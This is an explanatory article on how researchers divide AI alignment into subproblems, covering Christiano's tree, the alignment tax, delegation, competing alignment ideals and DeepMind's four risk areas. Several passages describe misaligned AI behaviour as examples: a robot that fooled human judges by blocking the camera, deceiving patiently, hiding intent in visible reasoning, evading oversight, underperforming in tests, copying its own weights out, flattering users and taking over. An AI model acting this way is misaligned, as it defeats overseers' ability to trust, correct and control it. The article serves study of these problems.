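# Decomposition trees for AI alignment: dividing the problem into subproblems and placing methods under each

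## What a decomposition tree is and what it is used for

A decomposition tree is a diagram or outline that repeatedly divides a goal into subproblems and lists methods under those not divided further. Researchers have drawn several for AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) also describes the task as stopping poorly understood systems from advancing goals that people do not endorse. It treats harm from incompetent systems as a separate problem from misalignment, which can occur in very competent systems.

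One example is a robot that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched it from a single fixed viewpoint. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which was easier than grasping and looked the same from that viewpoint. A researcher could respond by adding a second camera, giving better help to the people providing feedback, examining the network to find out what it had learned, or keeping such robots away from anything important. Each of these responses is reasonable and could grow into a research programme.

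The choice is harder for systems that do not exist yet. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote that researchers could only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. People also disagree about which values a system ought to serve. Different groups have therefore started from different guesses, and Leech and colleagues describe a field with several rival ways of dividing the problem, several naming conventions and contested hypotheses.

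### The parts of a tree

A householder who wants a dry cellar might write down this tree:

- Keep the cellar dry
  - Stop ground water from coming through the walls
    - Coat the walls
    - Dig a drain round the house
  - Stop the pipes from leaking
    - Replace the old pipes

The top line is the *root goal*, from which everything else derives. "Stop ground water from coming through the walls" and the two lines beneath it form a *branch*. The end points at the bottom are *leaves*. In a research tree, a leaf is normally a method or a concrete open problem.

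Drying the cellar requires stopping both the ground water and the leaking pipes, so the first division is an *AND split*, where the goal needs a solution to every subproblem. Either coating the walls or the drain might be enough to keep out the ground water, so the division under that branch is an *OR split*, where one solution is enough.

The two kinds of split combine reliabilities very differently. Leech and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops if either of its two detectors sees a stop sign. Each detector is 99.9% reliable. If they fail independently, both miss the same sign with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the pair is 99.9999% reliable. A car that needed both detectors to work would be only about 99.8% reliable. Leech and colleagues warn, however, that failures in machine perception tend to occur together, which makes the second detector much less useful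 than it would be if failures were independent. Similarly, a second alignment method under an OR split may add much less reliability if it rests on the same assumption as the first.

Suppose the householder coats the walls, replaces the pipes and still finds puddles in August, because warm air has come down the stairs and condensed on the cold floor. The first split was not *exhaustive*, since its parts did not cover every way the cellar could get wet. Its parts were not quite *mutually exclusive* either, because some cases fall under both. If the supply pipe leaks into the soil outside, the water comes in through the wall, and the builder and the plumber may each leave the job to the other.

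An easy way to make any split exhaustive is to add a line such as "stop water from any other source". This is a *residual branch*, defined only as everything else. It would have covered the condensation, but it would not have led anyone to buy a dehumidifier. A householder who had first asked whether water reaches the floor as liquid or as vapour would have found the condensation further down the tree and noticed that it had no method under it. People who draw alignment trees hope that a good split will likewise lead them to a subproblem nobody had listed. However, alignment has no theory as settled as the physics of water, which the householder could use to choose the split.

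### Starting from existing work

The alternative is to work from the bottom up by sorting existing research. Everitt and colleagues did this by hand. They took six published agendas and problem collections, inferred the agendas of three more groups from their recent publications, and drew a diagram connecting the problems the groups had in common.

Much of this was translation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the mathematical foundations of AGI, wrote about "error-tolerant design", while DeepMind wrote about "safe interruptibility". Everitt and colleagues connected both to corrigibility, the question of whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in it. They ended up with seven clusters:

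- value specification, or giving the system the right goals
- reliability, or making sure that it keeps pursuing them
- corrigibility
- security against adversaries
- safe learning, or avoiding fatal mistakes during training
- intelligibility, or building agents whose decisions people can understand
- societal consequences, which only the agenda of the Future of Life Institute was broad enough to cover

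This kind of map can help identify neglected work. Everitt and colleagues list five problems that had received less attention, including agents that create subagents, which may keep running after the original is shut down. Attention to the seven clusters was also uneven. Their survey of proposed solutions has several pages on value specification but only two paragraphs on security, one of them about a technique for verifying networks with 300 nodes. However, people had already named and written about all five neglected problems. Everitt and colleagues also warn that the biggest safety problem may be one that nobody has thought of, and combining existing lists would not reveal it.

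Software can also do the sorting. Kirchner and colleagues, in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), collected alignment papers and forum posts and used an algorithm to group them by their text. Their forum version, *A descriptive not prescriptive overview of current AI*, describes the steps. A language model called SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. UMAP then compressed the vectors so that the articles could be shown on a flat map. The team grouped the articles with k-means, which places k centres among the points, assigns each article to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its articles, and repeats until the centres settle. To pick k, they used the "elbow method", which means trying several values and stopping where one more cluster hardly tightens the groups. They stopped at five, though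 choosing that point is partly a matter of judgement.

Leech and colleagues report the five clusters and give examples. *Agent alignment* covers systems trained to carry out complex actions in a simulated or real environment. *Tool alignment* covers systems that classify, predict or generate, which in 2022 included language models. *Foundational work* is the search for theory to guide the rest, *value alignment* is the attempt to understand and extract human preferences, and *AI governance* is the study of the social and political side.

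The five clusters would make a poor decomposition tree. Two are defined by type of system, one by style of research and one by subject, so they don't divide the field by a single criterion. Adversarial training (training a system on inputs chosen to make it fail) appears among the examples for both agents and tools. The clusters also don't show what would have to be true for alignment to succeed. This isn't a flaw in the paper, since its title presents it as a description of the literature. But a gap between two clusters shows only that few people write abstracts of that kind, and there may be no work worth doing there.

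Both maps are now out of date, and other teams have sorted parts of the field in similar ways. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* grouped papers by citation instead of by wording, and cautioned that its categories (robustness, interpretability and reward learning) did not cover the whole field. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) combined automatic and manual sorting. Its team ran a keyword search over 37,260 abstracts from the main archive of computational linguistics, kept 1,089, and discarded clusters on unrelated topics, which left 790. Annotators then read all 790 titles and abstracts and judged 497 to be about alignment, of which 281 fitted the survey's narrower focus. They could not always tell what a paper was trying to align its system to, because terms were ambiguous and targets vague, so the team added automatic topic clusters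 to the manual labels.

### What people use a tree for

The most modest use is to orient newcomers. Kirchner and colleagues observe that alignment researchers share ideas quickly and across many media, which makes the field hard to understand for young researchers trying to enter it. One reader of Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, which sorts the approaches into broad categories, commented that it had helped them tell the strands apart after several well-known books on AI risk and a good deal of other material had not. The same reader asked whether other researchers had disagreed with the categories. A beginner has no way to check that, and may learn only one side of a dispute from a clear overview.

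A tree can also show how a single project serves the overall goal. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment* describes using a mental map of the field to get some idea of how each new paper might contribute to that goal. With a tree, a reader can start at a project's leaf and ask "why?" at each step up. If the answers run out before the root goal, either the tree is missing a link or the project doesn't serve the goal. The evidence for both uses is testimony from people who liked their maps. It is believable, and it may be enough for claims this small.

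The more ambitious use of a decomposition tree is finding missing work, which requires a list of what needs doing and a list of what people are doing. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index from 2023, supplies the second list. It opens by saying that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one, and that most existing maps are too old to help. It also notes that even a collection of links involves subjective choices. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* include a more recent index, "Shallow review of technical AI safety", from December 2025. Finding where researchers should be working but aren't requires comparing such an index with a tree derived from the goal.

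The tree must also come from the goal rather than from existing approaches. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a 2020 forum post that collects earlier maps, describes the 2019 tree by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, as a decomposition of the main approaches of its day. If someone draws a tree so that every existing approach has a place in it, few places will be empty even if work is missing.

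### What a tree leaves out

*Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* began with its writer's complaint that years of reading about alignment had yielded very little practical advice. It argues that most agendas list tractable subproblems and reasons to solve them, but give little explanation of why those subproblems are critical or why another group's set would not be a better choice. It proposes interactive explanations in which readers could question and expand each premise.

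A commenter asked what the proposed tree would add to existing maps such as Christiano's. The writer replied that those maps made it hard to tell what premises lie behind the work on a given problem and which events would make that work irrelevant. The writer also found it hard to tell from them whether solving a problem partially makes sense, or whether some efforts make no difference until something specific happens. In the writer's view, Christiano's tree had a different purpose, which was to show how research questions relate, with neighbouring questions sharing concepts and techniques.

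The case for including corrigibility in an alignment tree rests on the premise that AGI will be an agent, since an agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that AGI need not be an agent and could instead be a research process made up of many specialised tools. If he is right and developers build AGI that way, much of the work under corrigibility would serve little purpose. Others they cite reply that the incentive to turn tools into agents will be too strong, and that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent anyway. A tree that simply lists "corrigibility" as a branch doesn't show this dispute, even though the value of everything under that branch depends on it.

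The value of partial solutions varies just as much. Replacing half the old pipes should stop roughly half the leaks, while coating half a wall may achieve nothing, since water still comes in through the other half. A line on a diagram looks the same in both cases. In alignment, a partial solution might even do harm. Leech and colleagues argue that severely punishing a system during training for even mild deception only delays the problem, because the penalties favour systems that deceive patiently and opaquely. If so, people would no longer see the small deceptions that could have served as a warning.

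Other kinds of diagram can show some of this. The same collection of maps lists one by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, from August 2019, which links hypotheses, scenarios and agendas by relations such as support and entailment. It concentrates on the debated questions and is not presented as comprehensive. A tree leaves out that detail about premises but is presented as covering the whole goal, so it matters a great deal whether it does.

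Building a decomposition tree starts with choosing a root goal and dividing it into branches. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, the first division separates misuse from misalignment. The next steps are to divide misalignment further and place methods under the parts. One can then check whether the branches cover the goal, and only after that ask what a branch with no methods means. Another way to find open problems is to construct an argument that a particular system is safe.

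## Choosing the goal at the top

Researchers have put different goals at the top of their alignment trees: making AI go well, preventing severe harm, and solving "the alignment problem". The choice matters because a branch that is essential under one goal can be useless or even harmful under another. Similarly, a householder who only wants a dry cellar has no reason to move the boxes upstairs. If the goal is to protect what is in the boxes, moving them belongs near the top of the tree, and a drain round the house may not be worth digging.

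### Christiano's tree

Paul Christiano started from "make AI go well". He presented his tree at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and posted the main slide as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). He wanted to show how his own research fitted into the larger task, and the tree has most detail around that research. Slightly reworded, its main branches are:

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
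  - Make AI aligned
    - Pay the alignment tax
    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
      - Make existing algorithms alignable
        - Planning
        - Deduction
        - Learning
          - Outer alignment
            - Learn from a teacher
            - Go beyond the teacher
          - Inner alignment
            - Adversarial training
            - Transparency
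            - Verification
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

The first division is an AND split, so the goal requires every branch. Incompetent systems will bring little benefit, and capable systems that work against their operators may do great harm. The branch for coping with AI's impacts covers most of what people call AI policy or governance. It also includes the many important problems that Christiano has agreed would remain even if people could align AI.

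### Trying to help and managing to help

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense, now known as intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples because they think the operator likes them is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned assistant can also misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Learning more about the operator would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned.

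This definition gives competence its own branch. If "aligned" meant that the AI does what the operator wants, an aligned system would have to succeed as well as try, so most of the work on competence would belong in the alignment branch. Christiano's division separates out the part of the problem that ordinary AI research is less likely to solve. As *Mapping the Conceptual Territory in AI Existential Safety and Alignment* points out, the vast majority of AI research already aims at greater capability.

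This division also depends on a hope about how a well-motivated system would behave. Rohin Shah (2019) discussed the tree in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, an issue of his newsletter on alignment research. He expects systems with the right motivation to check with people before taking unusual, irreversible actions. If they do, modest competence might be enough to avoid catastrophe, and making their capabilities reliable would be less urgent than getting their motives right.

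Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's definition, doubted that all the urgent problems fall on the alignment side of this line. A system that wants to help might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might also produce philosophical arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Under Christiano's definition these are failures of competence, but Dai thought they were urgent too. He also questioned the hope about irreversible actions, because every action changes something permanently, and a system needs some idea of what people value before it can tell which changes matter.

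Christiano accepted part of this. His post had said that he disliked broader definitions partly because they included much less urgent problems. He told Dai that he should not have written that, because definitions are a bad way to rank research. He still wanted a separate name for the problem of motives so that people could work on it and compare its importance with that of other problems. That seems a good reason to separate it, but it leaves open how much work each part deserves. A reader who sees one box for "competence" and a dozen under "alignment" could easily mistake the difference for a judgment that alignment deserves more work.

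The tree's first division depends on the word "trying", but Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise because it is unclear what counts as an AI system's intention. He thinks it would be a mistake to equate intention with the objective used in training. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people are not generally trying to have as many descendants as possible. He expected a more precise concept to emerge, perhaps only after significant progress on the problem.

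*Mapping the Conceptual Territory* takes several other definitions of alignment from a post by the researcher David Krueger, including *holistic alignment*, in which the AI and the human have the same ultimate values. A holistically aligned system would almost by definition not cause a catastrophe through its own behaviour. However, checking that a machine shares all of someone's values looks much harder than checking that it is trying to do what they ask. Choosing the weaker property makes the alignment branch easier to solve but leaves more of the problem to the other two branches.

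### Paying the alignment tax or reducing it

Christiano divides the work under alignment by the alignment tax, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines as the additional cost of making AI aligned compared with building unaligned AI. Markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes.

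People can respond to the alignment tax by getting developers to accept it. They might persuade policymakers to care about the problem, or negotiate agreements under which all competitors accept the tax. Researchers can also reduce the tax by finding aligned methods that compete better with unaligned ones.

Success under this division depends on whether the extra amount developers will pay for an aligned system covers its extra cost, so the division is neither an AND split nor an OR split. Suppose an aligned system costs 10% more than an unaligned one, and developers are willing to pay 5% more. They will build the aligned system if research cuts the extra cost to 5%, if an agreement raises what they will pay to 10%, or if research and an agreement bring both figures to 7%. A small technical advance may therefore achieve nothing by itself but be enough when combined with a small political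 one, even though the two are on separate branches of the tree.

Shah noticed that the tree shows the tax under alignment but not under competence or coping with impacts. He assumed it was left out of the impacts branch for lack of space. He expected coping with impacts to need extra work too, though perhaps not technical work.

He also noticed that the tree has two places for strategy and policy. One kind of policy work helps people pay the technical tax, another helps them handle the impacts of AI, and better coordination can serve both. His example is the concern about publishing GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019. Researchers used the episode to develop ways of detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release models. Detection helps society cope with models already in use, while holding back a release is a way of paying the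 tax, because developers give something up for safety. (Shah assigns the two examples the other way round, which looks like a slip.) The branches therefore overlap, so someone who counted the work on each could count the same policy team twice, or wrongly conclude that a branch was neglected when its work was listed elsewhere.

### From learning algorithms to methods

Researchers can reduce the tax by improving algorithms that are already easy to align, such as ones whose beliefs and decisions people can easily interpret, until they perform competitively with other algorithms. Alternatively, they can make existing algorithms alignable. Christiano divides these existing algorithms into planning, deduction and learning, and discusses only learning in detail.

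A planning system could be misaligned because it judges possible actions by the wrong standard or uses a mistaken theory of how to choose. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory* expresses doubt that a valid deduction could be misaligned, since the axioms and rules completely determine which theorems follow. If people dislike the results, they seem to have chosen the wrong axioms. Shah replied that this would still be an alignment problem, and compared it with a system that perfectly maximises a badly chosen reward. He thinks a program that only proves theorems is probably harmless even if it isn't aligned with anyone, because it takes no high-impact actions.

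Shah observed in his newsletter that the kind of algorithm enters only at the fourth level of the tree. This makes the upper levels look independent of how AI works, but he was not sure they were. He thought the decomposition might suit powerful deductive systems less well, depending on how they became powerful, and wanted more concrete models of advanced AI to check it against. Developers have since built their most capable systems by training large neural networks, so Christiano's emphasis on learning was a good choice, but this does not show that his upper levels would suit another technology.

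For learning systems, Christiano separates outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment means giving training an objective that reflects what people want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective robustly, rather than a different one that also fits the training data. For example, if a red arrow marks the end of every training maze, a program trained to reach the end may learn to go to red arrows instead. It will then go to the wrong place if someone moves the arrow to the middle, even though the training objective was correct. Outer and inner alignment form an AND split, although other researchers question whether training problems divide so neatly.

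In the outer alignment branch, the choice of method depends on what the human teacher understands. If the teacher can demonstrate or judge the task, a system can imitate the teacher, learn from their feedback, or infer what they seem to want and pursue it. Christiano notes that feedback and inference tend to need less data than imitation, which matters when data from the teacher is expensive.

The harder problem is to go beyond the teacher, in situations that no human understands. Christiano lists three approaches:

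- **Extrapolate.** The system learns from a teacher in familiar cases and goes on behaving at least as well in unfamiliar ones. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory* considers this the least hopeful approach, because machine learning has a poor record in situations unlike its training.
- **Infer robust preferences.** The system works out what people really value, including where their actions fall short of it. A program that took every move of a weak chess player as a sign of what the player wanted would conclude that the player liked losing queens. To avoid this, the system needs a model of human mistakes, which it cannot infer from behaviour alongside the preferences without further assumptions.
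- **Build a better teacher.** People use AI to help them judge what they could not judge alone.

Christiano spent most of his time on amplification, one way of building a better teacher. A person who cannot answer a hard question may be able to split it into easier ones and combine the answers. Researchers train an AI to imitate a group of people doing this, then let copies of that AI answer the subquestions and train a stronger AI on the results. In debate, another such method, AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one and telling a lie is harder than exposing it.

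These leaves form an OR split only if at least one of them works, and nobody knew in 2019 whether any would. The interview summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* argues more modestly that amplification probably shares subproblems with whatever turns out to be important, even if it is not the answer to AI safety.

Christiano lists three methods under inner alignment: adversarial training, transparency tools for examining what the system has learned, and verification, which aims to prove that the system will behave in a certain way. Researchers had mostly studied these techniques to make capabilities reliable. Shah explained that they also belong under alignment because the system's motives, too, must hold up in new situations.

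### From one operator to many

*Mapping the Conceptual Territory* (2020) keeps Christiano's root and most of his branches. Its most important changes are a new branch for *deconfusion* research and a wider branch called *delegation*, which contains alignment as a special case.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the word "deconfusion" for work that lets people think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The institute compared itself to people who want to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics. They need to understand the problem before they can design the rocket. Work on what it means for a system to have a goal would belong under deconfusion.

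Deconfusion research fits awkwardly into a tree of subproblems because it helps people solve the problems on other branches but does not itself make any AI system competent or aligned. It may also change what those branches are. For example, if the concept of intention turned out to be useless for AI, the division between competence and intent alignment would have to be dropped. Giving the research its own branch at least shows readers that it exists. Strictly dividing Christiano's root into its parts would not have produced this branch, because deconfusion is not one of the ways in which AI goes well.

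The idea of delegation comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Alignment usually concerns one AI system and one person. It is not obvious what it would mean to align many systems with many people, but groups of people already delegate work to other groups, for example through organisations. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory* therefore treats alignment as *single/single delegation*, from one human to one system, which leaves room for cases with more humans, more systems, or both. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), an earlier work by the same writer, praises Critch's distinction between delegation and alignment.

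Suppose a hundred fishing companies each have an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants. Together they may empty the sea, even though every AI obeys its owner. Andrew Critch considered this general kind of harm the most likely source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he attributed it to externalities, the harms that competing AI systems and their owners impose on others.

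Shah gave the writer three reasons for working on one system and one person first, though he agreed that success there would not guarantee that AI goes well. First, it is a well-defined technical problem that people can work on in advance, without having to predict governments or public attitudes. Second, a solution would also help with cases involving many people. If a group wants a fair outcome, for example, it will need a way to build an AI that aims at the human idea of fairness. Third, Shah thought that courts, police, antitrust authorities and other institutions could handle the remaining problems better than technical researchers could. He supported people who worked on those problems as governance, and expected Critch to disagree most with his view of institutions.

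The dispute is therefore about who should do the work and when. Christiano's tree puts conflicts among many systems and owners under "cope with the impacts of AI", where they could be mistaken for a task for policymakers, whereas putting them under "delegation", beside alignment, makes them look like a task for engineers. *Mapping the Conceptual Territory* says little about these conflicts, partly because there was not much work to discuss. The new branch makes that shortage much easier to see, which counts in favour of redrawing the tree. But Critch and Krueger had already identified the problem, and the writer added the branch after reading them.

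### Making AI go well or preventing a disaster

Changing the root has larger effects than adding a branch. Competence is necessary if the goal is to "make AI go well", because incompetent systems would not bring the benefits people hope for, but it may be a danger if the goal is to "avoid extinction". *Mapping the Conceptual Territory* argues that systems below some level of competence pose no existential threat, and that the risk grows as they become more capable, if people or the systems themselves use that capability harmfully. A researcher who makes AI better at long-term planning could therefore contribute to a branch of Christiano's tree while making extinction more likely.

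Humanity cannot flourish if it is extinct, so avoiding extinction is necessary for AI to go well, but it is far from sufficient. A tree with avoiding extinction as its top goal could be complete and still omit most of what people want from AI.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper has a narrow root of this kind. It aims to prevent harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and divides them into four areas of risk. This root excludes minor errors, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong train time, and missed benefits, such as a useful medical system that nobody builds. The narrower goal is more practical because people can describe a disaster and ask which branch should have prevented it. They have no comparable test for "Make AI go well" because they disagree about what that would mean.

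If the goal at the root is only to avoid harm from advanced AI, a world that never builds it meets that goal. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution more strictly. People must avoid a bad form of AI takeover, but they must also have built the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents and be able to get a significant part of the benefits from some of them. Refusing to build such agents might be wise, but it would not be a solution under this definition. A tree with this root therefore needs a branch on getting useful work out of very capable systems, which a tree concerned only with preventing takeover could leave out.

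The root can also be a broad goal about harm. *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025) argues that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems, and criticises the tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. A tree with "reduce harm from AI" at the top would need branches for biased hiring software and accidents with self-driving cars. DeepMind's root would exclude most such cases because each harm is too small. Neither tree would be wrong, but a subproblem with no methods under it in one tree might not appear in the other.

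### Different goals under the same word

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in the position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that "solve AI alignment" contains several goals that can conflict, though it may look more definite than "make AI go well". They distinguish three ideals by what researchers are trying to align and what they are trying to align it with.

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
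|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behaviour that they can measure locally | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems in realistic use | An outside standard of what is good for society |
| Takeover avoidance | The outcomes that very advanced AI optimises for | Outcomes that do not involve a takeover |

A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its developers intended, meets the standard of task reliability. If it also addicts or polarises people, it fails the standard of social judiciousness. Neither judgement is evidence about whether a future system might seize power.

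The argument that these ideals compete is that some harms come from incompetence while others require competence. Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact, and someone who worries about misinformation has reason to reduce this. But a takeover would require a highly competent system, so someone who worries about takeover may object to making models more accurate without specific countermeasures. For example, a misaligned system could use greater awareness of its situation to evade oversight or deliberately underperform in a test. This is the same conflict over competence as before, except that both sides can say they are working on alignment.

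Jha and colleagues find another source of tension in the difference between getting an AI to do what people want and stopping it from doing what they do not want. In logic the two are the same. Let *D(a)* mean that the system performs action *a*, and *W(a)* that its developers want it to. "Everything it does is wanted" and "it does nothing unwanted" are then equivalent:

∀*a* (*D(a)* → *W(a)*) ⇔ ∀*a* (¬*W(a)* → ¬*D(a)*)

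In practice, people check the two over different sets of actions. They can measure success on a fixed set of mathematics problems, but they cannot list every way a system might go wrong. Training may raise the mathematics score while the model hallucinates more often elsewhere. Jha and colleagues point to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more often than GPT-4.5. They also cite work on models that write out their reasoning before answering, where training the reasoning to look acceptable can leave the bad behaviour in place and teach the model to hide its intent. A developer who looked only at the visible reasoning would record an improvement in reliability even though the system had become harder to supervise.

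Jha and colleagues agree that some work serves all three ideals. For example, removing harmful material from training data may reduce both social harm and the risk of takeover, with little loss of useful capabilities. But they think anyone who claims the ideals are broadly compatible needs to argue for it, and they have found no such argument in the published literature. They have not measured how often the ideals conflict in practice. They also leave open how far reducing hallucinations increases the capabilities that would help a system scheme against its overseers.

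They also reject the idea that a single concept of alignment could include all three ideals, because an intervention can advance one and set back another. That reason seems insufficient. An engineer can want a bridge to be both cheap and strong, even though extra steel adds strength and cost. Similarly, "make AI go well" could have branches for reliability, social effects and takeover. The conflicts do undermine the assumption that separate teams can solve the branches independently and combine the results afterwards. For example, lowering the hallucination rate might complete one team's branch and add to the work on another's.

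Christiano's definition matches none of the three ideals, which makes the choice of root even harder to see. A model that sincerely tries to answer a question but gets a fact wrong is misaligned by the standard of task reliability, while Christiano would call it aligned but insufficiently competent. The same research on hallucinations would so appear under "alignment" in one tree and "competence" in another, and someone who compared only the headings might think that one tree had overlooked it.

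Even the connotations of the words have changed. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes a researcher who said they did "just" alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The distinction matters for regulation. Jha and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act refers to alignment with human intent but does not distinguish between these ideals when it discusses auditing. An auditor could test a model carefully for demographic bias when the pressing question was whether it could copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

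## Making the first cut: misuse, misalignment and other risks

In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a document that sorts the harms AI could cause into a few broad kinds. Both documents separate misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, where an AI system causes harm against people's wishes. They divide the remaining harms differently, so the same blackout can fall under "mistakes" in one scheme and "misaligned AI" in the other. Some critics would not start with misuse and misalignment.

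### DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out DeepMind's scheme. (Its first author, Rohin Shah, also commented on Christiano's tree.) The paper groups risks that call for similar countermeasures, or *mitigations*, which is a practical criterion for a company planning its defences. It therefore divides risks by features such as who has bad intentions, rather than by subject. For example, it has no separate area for cyberattacks, because an attack by a criminal and one by a disobedient AI may need different defences.

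The four areas are:

- *Misuse*: a user intentionally gets the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure. The driver of the risk is that the user is an adversary.
- *Misalignment*: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that survive human checks, although it knows they are wrong. Here the AI is the adversary.
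- *Mistakes*: the AI system causes harm without realising it. While running a power grid, it might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. The driver is the complexity of the real world.
- *Structural risks*: harm arises from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one of them is at fault. The drivers include incentives and culture.

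Nobody intends the harm from a mistake or a structural risk, and DeepMind separates the two by time. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs, during which society stays roughly the same, such as an AI burning out a power line. A structural risk builds up so slowly that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. For example, a country's electricity companies might spend ten years handing control to AI systems until nobody else can run the grid. Changing one person's behaviour or fixing one AI system would not prevent this.

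### What an AI system "knows"

The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes, and Shah and colleagues use it much more broadly than usual. They call an AI system's behaviour misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. A factor counts if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to predict it, even if the system cannot put it into words.

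An *extrinsic reason* lies in the outside world. Suppose an AI makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the AI. The joke is a mistake, because the harm depends on a fact the AI didn't have. If the user had mentioned the funeral and the AI had made the joke anyway because its training rewarded jokes, the reason would presumably be intrinsic and the joke would be a case of misalignment.

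This wide meaning covers many systems that don't seem to be scheming. One of the paper's examples is a system that rejects too many loan applications from minority groups because part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's protected status. Another is an assistant that flatters its users. In one study, its opinion of an argument agreed with the user's stated view 80% of the time. A third is a stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when someone detects it. Such a system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate. A person who sincerely believed this might count as not knowing that the trades were illegitimate, but the system's belief comes from its training, so its behaviour is still misaligned.

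This definition has the advantage of making misalignment a property of the AI system itself, so people could in principle rule it out without studying the world around the system. They would have to know everything the AI knew when it produced an output, and always judge correctly whether to endorse that output. Shah and colleagues call this *informed oversight*. Informed oversight would not help if an AI designed a new compound with destructive properties that the AI had not foreseen. That would be a mistake, and preventing it would take other precautions. The definition follows from DeepMind's criterion because it groups the harms that better oversight of the AI could prevent.

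The boundary is less clear when a system has the information but lacks the skill to use it. The paper's present-day example of a mistake is an AI that took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested adding glue to a pizza to make the cheese stick. Unlike the funeral, the sarcasm was in material the AI had. If a probe showed that the model had registered the sarcasm internally, the same suggestion could count as misalignment. Shah and colleagues write that mistakes come from a lack of capability as well as a lack of information, but an extrinsic reason covers only causes outside the system. A team might have to examine a model's internals to know which branch a failure belongs to.

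### Cases that fall under two areas

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind write that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". As an example of overlap, they describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company. They expect that using the mitigations for both misuse and misalignment will usually help in such cases, but leave open whether some combinations of risks need their own mitigations.

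A more common overlap occurs when an AI knows a request is harmful and carries it out anyway, which fits the definitions of both misuse and misalignment. Daniel Filan raised this case with Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's co-authors, in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Albanie agreed, and said that the main benefit of the areas was in organising mitigations. Filan also asked about one AI getting dangerous information from another, so that the first is misaligned and the second is misused. Albanie replied that people were thinking about this a great deal but that the paper left it out of scope.

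Katja Grace had argued years earlier, in her AI Impacts post *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), that overlaps might be the normal case. She defined the two terms by who wanted the bad outcome, and found them less helpful for thinking about specific scenarios. She thought a likely route to disaster was AI that gives some people what they want at the expense of distant or future resources that they don't care about. In her closing example, Bob gets a great business while an AI with bad values gets the future. The outcome requires both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI. Under DeepMind's definition, even Bob's misuse is doubtful, because he accepts the harm but doesn't intend it.

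*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* raises a similar problem about people who knowingly take risks for personal gain. It argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. "Accident" makes the result sound unpredictable, and "misuse" suggests that someone intended it. DeepMind's term "mistake" has the same weakness, because it depends on what the AI knew, not what its owners knew. If a company installed an AI to run a power grid after its engineers had warned of a blackout, the blackout would still count as the AI's mistake, even though the company's decision was what most needed preventing.

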